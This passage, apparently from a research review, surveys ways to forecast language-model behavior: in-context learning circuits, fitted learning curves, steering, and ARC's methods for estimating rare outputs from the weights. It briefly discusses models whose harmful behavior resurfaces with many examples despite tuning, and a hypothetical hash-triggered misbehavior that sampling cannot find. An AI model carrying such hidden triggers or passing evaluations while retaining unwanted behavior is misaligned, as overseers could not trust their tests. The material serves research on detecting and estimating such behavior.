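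Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on twelve-example prompts with two, three, four or six classes, which have six, four, three or two matching slots respectively. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 Qwen heads and 124 of 125 Llama heads. This is a fairly easy test, because the formula has two adjustable constants per head to fit four conditions, and it can hardly miss by 0.1 on a head that puts only a few hundredths of its attention on the slots. The fit is more impressive for the sharpest reading heads, whose attention to matching slots ranged from about 0.45 with six classes to 0.6–0.8 with two.

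They then kept the constants and predicted attention on prompts with one example per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. This is a real forecast for a new kind of prompt, and it mostly worked, but 0.07 is not small when the constants above give one matching slot out of six an attention of only 0.17.

The success is also slightly puzzling because, if no label repeats, the gate should be closed and the sink's score should be higher than on the prompts used for fitting. This may partly explain why the formula did better in Llama, where the gate is weaker.

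### Why it failed on longer prompts

Gao and Gao decided in advance that the median error for prompts with eighteen examples should be below 0.07. It was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. The formula predicted too much attention for 92–94% of the heads, so averaging over heads would not remove the error.

The formula fails because the shares of attention that each head gives to the sink and to the matching slots are nearly fixed, however many examples there are. In the worked example, if the sink accounted for all of c, its share should fall from 0.37 with twelve examples to 0.28 with eighteen. In Qwen's sharpest readers, it stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 at both lengths. The total share given to the matching slots hardly changed either. In one reader it was 0.18 with six slots and 0.19 with nine, so each slot received less. A forecast of no change would probably have been more accurate than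 the formula.

For the budget to stay fixed, with the share at 0.55 and nine of eighteen slots matching, c must rise from 30 to 45, the same 50% increase as in the number of examples. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because a longer prompt has more ordinary words, and the formula held their total mass constant. But the sink is a single position at either length, so its score would have to rise by 0.41 nats relative to the slots for its mass to grow by half. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why the budgets stay fixed, and their fits don't help because the sink and the ordinary words enter the formula only as a sum.

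The assumption that all matching slots have the same score is also approximate. The readers attend more to recent slots. The score rises by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first slot to the last, so the last gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention. Wang and colleagues found a similar preference in function-vector heads. Clear examples got more attention than ambiguous ones, but the difference disappeared when they gave the ambiguous examples keys taken from clear ones.

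In Gao and Gao's models, the brakes offset the readers' bias toward recent slots, but only on average. Reordering the examples left the mean margin unchanged but moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. A forecast that uses only the number of examples will miss these changes, even if it gets the average right.

Budgets may behave differently on other tasks. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced a circuit that applies abstract rules to arbitrary tokens and found that the causal contribution of single heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. We therefore can't assume fixed contributions for shorter prompts or other tasks. The result is still compatible with a fixed budget between twelve and eighteen examples, because a head's contribution can grow without more attention, and Wessel's range starts where examples matter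 most.

### The other predictions

Gao and Gao ran similar experiments on labels that are ordinary words, on four sizes of Qwen3, and on an instruction-tuned model. These are some of their advance predictions, including the ones already described:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Median attention error below 0.07 with 18 examples | 0.15 in Qwen, 0.13 in Llama |
| Removing seven heads lowers the margin by 0.3–0.5 nats | Fell by 0.16 |
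| With word labels, at most ten further late heads matter | 37 did |
| The 0.6B model's margin with rare-word labels is below 0.3 nats | 0.62 |
| The brakes' total effect grows at every model size | Grew up to 4B, then fell |
| Training on prompts with many examples strengthens the brakes | No clear change |
| Instruction tuning makes word meanings count for more, but not examples | Both grew about 2.5 times |
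| Removing unnamed late heads helps when labels contradict their meanings | Held in SmolLM3 and Llama |
| The margin on such labels rises with model size | Held at all four sizes |

Two predictions held, and both specified only a direction. All four numerical predictions missed, although the interval for the seven heads is wide enough to include the predicted range.

The experiments with word labels separate the influence of the examples on the answer from the influence of the labels' meaning. For prompts about animals and food, one version uses "animal" and "food" as the correct labels, and the other swaps them. The examples support the required answer in both versions, but the meaning of the labels supports it only in the first. Half the sum of the two margins therefore measures the influence of the examples, and half the difference measures the influence of meaning.

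| Nats | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Margin, natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, exchanged labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Influence of examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Influence of meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

Earlier behavioral work had found that only large models follow exchanged labels. These results suggest that models don't need a new part to do this. Even the 0.6B model has readers, brakes and a gate, but the influence of the examples and the influence of the labels' meanings cancel almost exactly. In larger models, the examples have more influence relative to the meanings.

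The trend is orderly, but the effects of the individual parts are harder to extrapolate. The summed effect of the brakes was 0.8 nats at 0.6B, 1.2 at 1.7B, 3.8 at 4B and 3.3 at 8B, so a line through the first three would have overestimated the last. Adding the gate direction to prompts without repeats raised the margin by 1.75 nats at 0.6B, 0.95 at 1.7B, 0.25 at 4B and 1.11 at 8B.

Instruction tuning is the clearest case of a circuit that still works in another version of a model but has a different-sized effect. The 189 heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B still retrieved labels in the tuned version, but the influence of the examples rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats. A forecast based on the base model would have been too low by a factor of about 2.5.

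### From attention to an answer

The formula predicts where heads attend, but Gao and Gao don't extend it to predict a margin or the probability of "bar". To do that, a forecaster would have to measure in every model how much each reader writes per unit of attention, how the copiers and late MLP layers respond, and how strongly the brakes counteract these effects. When Gao and Gao stopped the late layers from responding to the readers, about two-thirds of the readers' effect disappeared in Qwen, but none of it did in Llama.

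Errors in attention would also carry over into the total. In the worked example, the formula gives 0.63 where a fixed budget would give 0.55, an overestimate of 14%. Since nearly all the heads err in the same direction, summing over ninety readers would preserve that bias. A forecaster also can't count attention to the sink as zero output, because swapping the content at the sink position for that of another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats.

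The setting is also narrow. Most of the evidence concerns two labels, short sentences and at most twelve examples, in base models with three to four billion parameters. The largest model Gao and Gao tested has eight billion. They found the circuit's main parts in three model families and have released their code and prompts. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared in the month since the study came out.

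## Fitting the learning curve without a circuit

To predict how often a model will answer "bar" with 64 examples in the prompt, a forecaster can run the model on prompts with one, two, four and eight examples, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate. This doesn't require a circuit, because the formula has only a few constants and makes no reference to heads or layers. It is the main alternative to the approaches described so far. Those approaches are not yet hard to outperform, since Gao and Gao's formula for attention failed when prompts grew from twelve examples to eighteen.

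### Four formulas

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four formulas for the learning curve, which is the probability of the target answer as a function of the number of examples. Three of them describe the loss, meaning the negative log-probability of that answer, after n examples:

| Curve | Loss after n examples |
|---|---|
| Power law | C · n^(−α) + L |
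| Bounded power law | C · (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + L |
| Logistic | C / (1 + (n/n₀)^α) + L |

L is the loss that remains no matter how many examples the prompt contains. C sets the size of the loss that examples can remove, α sets how quickly they remove it, and n₀ is roughly the number of examples at which the curve bends. If L is zero and the loss is 2 nats with one example and 1 nat with four, the power law has C = 2 and α = 0.5, and it predicts 0.5 nats with sixteen. These losses correspond to probabilities of 14%, 37% and 61%. With no examples, the power law gives an infinite loss, while the other two formulas give C + L.

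These three formulas describe a shape without explaining it. Arora and colleagues derived the fourth from Bayes' rule, by treating the model as a learner that is unsure which task produced the prompt. In the simplest case there are two candidates, the target task and an alternative. Let ρ be the prior, the learner's initial probability for the target task. Let p be the probability that the target task gives to each example, and q the probability that the alternative gives to it. If all n examples are equally informative, Bayes' rule gives

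belief in target task = ρp^n / (ρp^n + (1 − ρ)q^n)

The next answer has probability p under the target task and q under the alternative. Weighting each by the learner's belief gives

P(answer) = (ρp^(n+1) + (1 − ρ)q^(n+1)) / (ρp^n + (1 − ρ)q^n)

Real examples span several tokens and differ in how much they reveal, so Arora and colleagues replace n with Kn, where K is a fitted constant for learning efficiency. The log-odds of the target task are then a straight line in the number of examples:

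log-odds of target task = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) + K · n · log(p/q)

Here is an invented case with ρ = 0.01, p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and K = 1:

| Examples | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief in target task | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Probability of target answer | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Each constant controls a different part of the curve. The curve starts near q if the prior is small, and it ends near p. The prior determines how long the curve stays low, and halving K would stretch the curve to twice its length. Cutting the prior tenfold, to 0.001, would delay the rise by about two examples and leave the final probability at 0.9.

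This also shows why extrapolation is hard. The curve hasn't begun to level off in the first two columns, so a forecaster who has seen only those knows q fairly well but knows almost nothing about p.

### How well the curves extrapolate

Arora and colleagues tested the formulas in a setting where the right answer was known. They trained small GPT-2-style models on synthetic sequences from five hidden Markov models, random processes whose visible symbols depend on unseen states. They fitted each formula once to whole learning curves and once to only the first 5% of each curve, and scored the second fit on the remaining 95%. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average probability.

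| Formula | Constants for five tasks | Fit to whole curve | Forecast from first 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Power law | 15 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Bayesian, no shared constants | 31 | 0.027 | 0.182 |

The formulas fit whole curves almost equally well, so a good fit is no reason to prefer one over another. Their forecasts differ a lot, and the Bayesian law's were the best. Bayes' rule alone can't explain this, because the version in the last row uses the same rule and did worst. That version has a separate constant for the probability of each task's examples under every other task, and the short stretch of data doesn't determine them all. The better version shares many of these constants between tasks. A different way of sharing them, also with 16 constants in total, gave an error of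 0.060, about the same as the power law's.

The advantage also shrank quickly with more data. From the first 5%, the Bayesian law gave the best forecasts at all five model depths that showed in-context learning. From the first 10%, its forecasts were still the best for the models with three and four layers, but the power law's were better for those with eight, twelve and sixteen.

Arora and colleagues then fitted the formulas to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests covered commonsense and logic questions, three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. The average error was 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Because the formulas were fitted to whole curves, these results show that they can describe large models' behavior but don't test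 whether they can forecast it.

The averages also hide wide differences between behaviors. On the personality questionnaires, the Bayesian law's error for Llama 3.1 405B was at most 0.015. On harmful requests, the law's error ranged from 0.19 to 1.21 across the seven models. The highest error was for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the average probability. The other three formulas did about equally badly on that model, so the cause is probably scatter between prompts that no smooth curve could fit.

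### What post-training does to the curve

Because each constant in the Bayesian law has a meaning, Arora and colleagues could ask which ones change when developers train a model to avoid a behavior. In the synthetic models, fine-tuning on one of the five processes shifted the prior abruptly toward that process after passing some threshold, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach it. Preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, changed the prior and also lowered the per-example probabilities, even for the favored process. All the formulas fitted worse as preference tuning continued.

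They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had lower priors for the unwanted behaviors, but its posterior for them still approached 1 as examples accumulated. They concluded that instruction tuning changes only the prior and leaves intact what the model has learned about the task. If so, tests on short prompts overstate how thoroughly tuning has removed a behavior, because the tuned model needs more examples to show the behavior but eventually shows it just as strongly.

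Their fitted constants support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. On the three personality questionnaires, the learning efficiency K was less than half as large in the tuned model (0.064 against 0.155 for one trait), and the per-example probability p rose from about 0.6 to almost 1. On harmful requests, K rose from 0.015 to 0.035 and p fell from 0.85 to 0.39. The prior was clearly not the only constant that changed, but the speed of learning may have changed less than these figures suggest, because it depends on K · log(p/q) and changes in K and p can offset each other.

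A task with an exact Bayesian answer allows a cleaner test. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to label inputs that followed either a simple rule or, in some sequences, a richer one. After further training without the richer rule, the prior for that rule implied by the models' predictions fell from 0.25 to about one in 25 million, and the predictions otherwise stayed close to those of a Bayesian learner with that prior. Changing the training objective instead left the prior unchanged and multiplied the log-odds by eight to ten. So training can change only the prior, at least in small models.

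In the same study, Li and colleagues measured how strongly 14 checkpoints of larger language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, responded to evidence for the richer rule. None of the 126 response curves matched a Bayesian learner with any prior. With three pieces of evidence, the models made 9–43% of the shift that an ideal learner would make, whereas any Bayesian learner with a prior of at least 0.005 would have made over 80%. A fitted prior can therefore be a useful summary of a curve even if the model does not compute it.

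### Examples and steering in one formula

The formula from Bigelow and colleagues mentioned earlier, which adds the effects of steering and examples in log-odds, is also a learning curve. In full it is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The constant a converts steering strength into nats, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, which corresponds to the prior. The last term is the evidence from the examples.

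If every example were independent and equally informative, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, as it does in the Bayesian law. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) confirmed this linear growth in a controlled arithmetic task. Language models usually gain less from later examples. Earlier work found that the loss on the Nth example, above its eventual floor, falls roughly as A·N^(−α). Adding this up over N examples gives about A·N^(1−α) / (1 − α), so γ stands for A / (1 − α). This discount doesn't come from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues took it from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which used it to model small transformers.

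The formula also gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which the target behavior becomes more likely than its opposite. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Take b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.4. Without steering, N* = 5^1.67, or about 15 examples. A steering push of +1 nat lowers it to 3.75^1.67, or about 9, and a push of −1 nat raises it to about 21. The probabilities are:

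| Examples | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Steering adds 1 nat | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The crossover point is very sensitive to α. If α were 0.5 instead of 0.4, with the other constants unchanged, the crossover would come at 25 examples instead of 15. But the two curves are identical with zero examples or one, and with four examples they give probabilities of 0.08 and 0.10. To tell the curves apart using only these short prompts, someone would have to measure the average probability to within about a percentage point.

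Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring long prompts as well. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five personas, using 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 examples, 33 steering strengths, and 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. They fitted the constants on nine-tenths of the steering strengths and predicted the behavior at the rest, repeating this until every strength had been predicted. This test gave the correlation of 0.98 mentioned earlier, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the real ones at 0.97.

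Results were similar in other models. The correlation for predicted probabilities was 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The correlation for crossover points was 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. For personas that Llama-3.1-8B already tended to adopt, the correlation for predicted probabilities was lower, at 0.87.

This is impressive for a formula with four constants, but the test was narrower than what forecasting usually requires. The held-out cases were new steering strengths at prompt lengths already included in the fit, so the test did not involve predicting behavior with 64 examples from prompts with eight. The constants also have to be refitted for each model. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, while the 8-billion-parameter model often needed more. The correlations also don't show how far off the predictions were in nats or number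 of examples.

The formula has limits besides its poorer fit to raw data. It describes a choice between a concept and its opposite. Bigelow and colleagues also tried it on a sentiment task with three labels (a correlation of 0.96), but the labels still followed one of two schemes, the usual one or a permuted one. Even in models where steering works, too strong a push moves the answers toward 50%, despite a long prompt full of consistent examples. The usable range was about −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two, and Bigelow and colleagues could find these ranges only by running the model.

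Steering also may not act like a change of prior. If it does, it should add the same number of nats however much evidence follows. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. In two models with 8 billion parameters, a steering vector could produce the same prediction as a record of past tosses. Sixteen new tosses then undid the vector's effect, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. In a third model, with a different kind of attention, the effect persisted. The researchers added some vectors once, near the end of the record, and kept others in place throughout, so the result may depend on how long the steering lasts.

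### What a curve leaves out

The number of examples is a poor measure of evidence when the form of the evidence changes. Li and colleagues measured how many new tosses it took to balance 64 earlier ones. Nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters needed 20 to 53 new tosses when the prompt listed the 64 outcomes and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. An ideal observer would need 64 in both cases. A curve fitted to written-out examples may therefore be wrong for a prompt that summarizes them, even if both prompts lead to the same prediction now.

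Smooth averages can also hide irregular behavior. *EdgeBench* (2026) follows AI agents as they work on tasks for 12 hours at a time. A logistic curve in log time fits the average scores well, but scores on single tasks show long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and setbacks. Averaging over prompts could hide similar jumps. If half of the prompts switch to "bar" at the fourth example and half at the sixteenth, the average stays at one half between those points, and a forecast based on it will be badly off for every single prompt.

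On ordinary text there may be no single curve to fit. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. The amount of evidence in a sentence depends so much on its content that they did not try to model that amount as a function of length. Instead, they trained linear probes on the model's activations, and the probes predicted its ratings closely. But a probe needs the activations, so it can predict a rating only after the model has read the sentence.

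Three further gaps matter more for safety. First, a forecaster can fit a curve only to a behavior they thought to measure. Second, the curve assumes the model keeps using the same strategy, but a model can switch strategies from one prompt to the next, as described earlier. A Bayesian model can handle such a switch if the researcher already knows both strategies. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* did this for small transformers that either memorize their training tasks or generalize beyond them, and its Bayesian model predicted the transformers' outputs well across three settings and hundreds of training runs. For a large model, nobody has a complete list of strategies.

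Third, curves reveal little about rare events. If a behavior occurs on one prompt in ten thousand, a sample of 100 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, and the fitted average will then be close to zero only because the sample contains no examples of the behavior. The next section covers attempts to estimate such probabilities from the weights.

Circuits could in principle help with all three, because they describe what the model computes even when it isn't producing the behavior. So far they have not given better forecasts. Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which has four constants, predicted average probabilities across dozens of steering strengths in several models, while Gao and Gao's numerical predictions were mostly wrong and did not include the probability of an answer. The comparison is uneven, because Gao and Gao's hardest test used longer prompts and the formula has not had an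 equivalent test. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same short prompts and score their forecasts for longer ones in nats, prompt by prompt.

### Could a circuit supply the constants?

A forecaster could also combine the two approaches by replacing some of the fitting with measurements inside the model. Two of the four constants are already easy to get. The forecaster can read b from the model's output on prompts without examples. For weak steering, a is the slope of the log-odds along the steering vector, and one gradient calculation per prompt gives that slope. The other two constants, γ and α, describe how the effect of examples accumulates and are hard to get.

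Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) made the closest attempt so far in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each either B or C, and measured how the log-odds between two answer words changed with the number of Bs. Neither answer was correct, so the only thing to explain was how the model responded to the count. For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, the log-odds rose roughly linearly with the number of Bs. The slope corresponds to γ with α at zero.

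They then used prompts with 50 and 150 Bs to look for the heads responsible, and tested those heads over the full range from 0 to 200. Ablating between one and twelve heads reduced the slope by 65–90%. On a plain-language task that asked which of two states more reports supported, ablating eight of the heads found with symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

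A few heads can account for most of a learning curve's slope. But Li and colleagues measured the slope by running the model and then showed which heads it depends on, rather than calculating it from what the heads attend to and write. They prove that adding up the heads' direct effects gives nearly the right answer when later components and normalization add little, but self-repair often violates this condition.

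Their results also show that one slope isn't enough, because the order of the symbols can matter about as much as their count. Changing only the order moved the log-odds by 0.3 to 1.8 nats, while going from 50 to 150 Bs moved them by 0.2 to 3.2 nats. The heads involved also changed with the order. When all the Bs came first, a single head accounted for 88% of the slope, but when they came last, twelve heads accounted for only 65%. Activations from a set of eight heads chosen for one ordering sometimes reproduced most of the effect in another, but sometimes left the output further from the target than no intervention did.

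For now, a circuit may be more useful for choosing the variables in a formula than for setting its constants. With Gao and Gao's gate, for example, two prompts with the same number of examples, N, can have very different accuracy depending on whether any label repeats. A curve in N alone would average the two kinds of prompt together, but a forecaster who knows about the gate can fit a separate curve for each. The constants would still come from running the model, but the forecast would no longer depend on the proportion of each kind in the sample.

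## Estimating behavior from the weights

The methods described so far all involve running the model, whether to measure its heads or to fit a curve. But the weights determine what the model will do. In principle, a forecaster could use them to calculate how often it will answer "bar" over a range of prompts, even if the rate is too low to show up in a sample. Some researchers also treat such a calculation as a test of explanations. Someone who understands a network should be able to calculate how well it performs with less work than trying every input.

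### From an explanation to a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 parameters. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starts, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

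To get a guarantee from this explanation, Gross and colleagues write a program that computes a number from a model's weights. They prove that this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Most of the full proof is a record of the program's run on one model, so they measure the proof's length in arithmetic operations. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the value that would most harm the model's answer, a method they call pessimal ablation.

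| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Brute force | Nothing (it tries all 16.8 million inputs) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | Also how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that a head outputs a weighted average. If the model is right on every sequence that contains only an input's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers, it is also right on the input itself, so the program can skip most inputs. The subcubic proof saves more work by grouping the smaller numbers and assuming the worst case for each group. It needs a sixteenth of the operations, but the guarantee falls by 25 percentage points. Without a trick for handling quantities that barely vary, the guarantee falls to 35%.

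A guarantee of 70% accuracy for a model that is right 99.9% of the time is valid but would make a poor forecast. The guarantees were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely, so they measure something about the explanation's quality. Gross and colleagues also note that it takes only a little extra work to extend the method from accuracy to log-loss, which would give bounds in nats.

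The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors compound. In these models, the attention scores between all pairs of numbers form a table that is the product of four matrices. One simple pattern in the table is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with that pattern causes little error. But a short proof cannot multiply the matrices out. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became trivial.

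Suppose that 100 components each have an error of up to 0.01 nats. The total error could be as large as 1 nat, but if the errors are independent, it is typically about 0.1. The worst case also grows with depth. If each layer could at most double an error, a proof covering ten layers would have to allow for one about a thousand times as large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice, and therefore none that could be used to shorten the proof. A transcoder's reconstruction error would cause the same difficulty in a larger model.

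### Best guesses instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, and that it is often very hard to prove that two parts don't interact. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although a tenth is clearly the best guess.

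ARC proposes making the same kind of guess about networks. The estimator treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relationship, then revises the estimate. ARC calls this a heuristic explanation. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote one for the transformers that pick the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did.

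In the example with 100 components, a heuristic estimate would allow for a typical error of 0.1 nats instead of 1. This would be badly wrong if the errors pointed in the same direction, as nearly all of them did in Gao and Gao's attention forecasts for longer prompts. The accuracy of a heuristic estimate therefore depends on how well the researcher has searched for structure such as this.

ARC scores an explanation in bits, by adding the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains once we accept it. One of its examples is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, takes 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107. One half of the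 circuit is also the negation of the other half. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits, and then no surprise remains. Free parameters count toward the explanation's bits, so a researcher can't improve the score just by adding adjustable constants.

ARC has not settled on a formal definition of a good heuristic estimator. A *Research update* rejected one candidate definition, which was based on accuracy.

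### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete standard, which is to do at least as well as random sampling. If we run a network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that a method based on the network's structure can always match this error with about the same amount of computation:

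average over c of (G − true mean for c)² ≤ (average variance) / N

Here c is a randomly chosen question about the network, and G is the estimate, calculated from c, the weights and an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can't be much longer than the weights. For label prompts, c could specify the two labels and the number of examples, and the true mean would be the average probability of the right label over all choices of sentences. An earlier version of the conjecture had only one question per network, so the explanation could just contain the answer.

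The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. The main idea is that the estimator must never assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 each time. A pollster would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it still uses an average of 0 for the inputs it hasn't checked. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, which the estimator needs to be given.

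This rule can make estimates worse when the explanation is incomplete, but knowing the structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each one separately, with about three million samples in total. Without that knowledge, it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to observe the output even once.

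ARC conjectures only that its methods can match sampling, because some networks have little structure to exploit, but it expects them to do much better on trained networks. The explanations are meant for an algorithm, not for people, and could be as large and hard to read as the network itself. If the methods succeed, forecasters will therefore get their numbers, but not necessarily a circuit they can understand.

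### Estimating the probability of a rare output

ARC had already tested some simpler methods on language models. The task, low-probability estimation, is to estimate the probability of an output too rare to find by sampling. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on transformers with one, two and four layers and up to roughly a million parameters. The prompts consisted of tokens drawn independently at each position, and the rare event was that a particular token, such as "tree", had the highest logit. The methods could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which the researchers measured separately with a billion runs.

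Two of the methods extrapolate from the activations in ordinary runs. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the activations that produce the logits and estimates the rare token's probability from its tail, but the tails of the real distribution had a different shape. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each run's final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand runs give a million artificial vectors. A sorting algorithm counts the vectors that produce the rare token without checking them all.

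The other approach was importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then weights each prompt to correct for the difference. A prompt that is 50 times as likely under the new distribution as the old one counts for a fiftieth as much. One version used gradients to make tokens that favored the event more common at each position. The second took a random walk through possible prompts, swapping tokens in ways that tended to raise the target's logit.

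Both versions of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the normal distribution and plain sampling. So the methods that searched for suitable prompts did better than those that analyzed activations. This is only weak evidence against using a model's internals, because the decomposition used only the last layer, and importance sampling also uses internal information, namely gradients. Importance sampling also needs a way to find prompts that trigger the event. Hilton points out that it may be practically impossible to find a trigger that depends on a cryptographic hash, even if the branch that checks for it is visible inside the model.

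A further problem is that the properties of real prompts are correlated. In another post, *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi (2025) imagines a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property occurs in 2 of every 10,000 prompts and they are independent, all three occur together with a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The weights may contain no information about which probability is closer to the truth.

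Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, also doubts that anyone could estimate how often ChatGPT would end a long response to ten random words with "I want to kill you". There are too many ways for a story to reach that ending. ARC's usual answer is that an estimate only needs to be as good as the model's own knowledge, but Matolcsi could never find out exactly what that means.

### Following a distribution through a random network

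ARC then turned to networks that are simpler to analyze. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents an algorithm that beats sampling on MLPs with random weights. The algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

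It does this by tracking cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution and are zero if there are none. The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
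2. At each weight matrix, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function with polynomials and use them to estimate the cumulants of its output.
4. Repeat this for every layer, and report the means at the end.

If the input to a ReLU neuron is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A formula gives this immediately, whereas an average over 1,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.02. In later layers, the inputs are no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm needs higher-order cumulants as well as the mean and variance. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n neurons per layer, its squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider.

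Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of their experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and the same number of arithmetic operations, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10–100 times smaller for four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count operations. In actual running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling because, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize it for hardware.

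The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities as low as about one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no cases, and its typical error would be larger than that of always guessing zero.

Wu and colleagues don't know how to match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the network is narrow and the estimate has to be very precise. They also assume inputs with a known formula, but the prompts people write are available only as examples. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random MLPs.

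Training causes a more basic problem, because the algorithm assumes that higher-order relationships among features are weak. Suppose two features are each randomly +1 or −1, and a third is their product. Every pair of features is uncorrelated, so an algorithm that tracks only means and covariances treats all three as independent, even though any two determine the third. Such relationships are usually weak in a wide random network, but training can make the output depend on one of them.

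### The plan for trained networks

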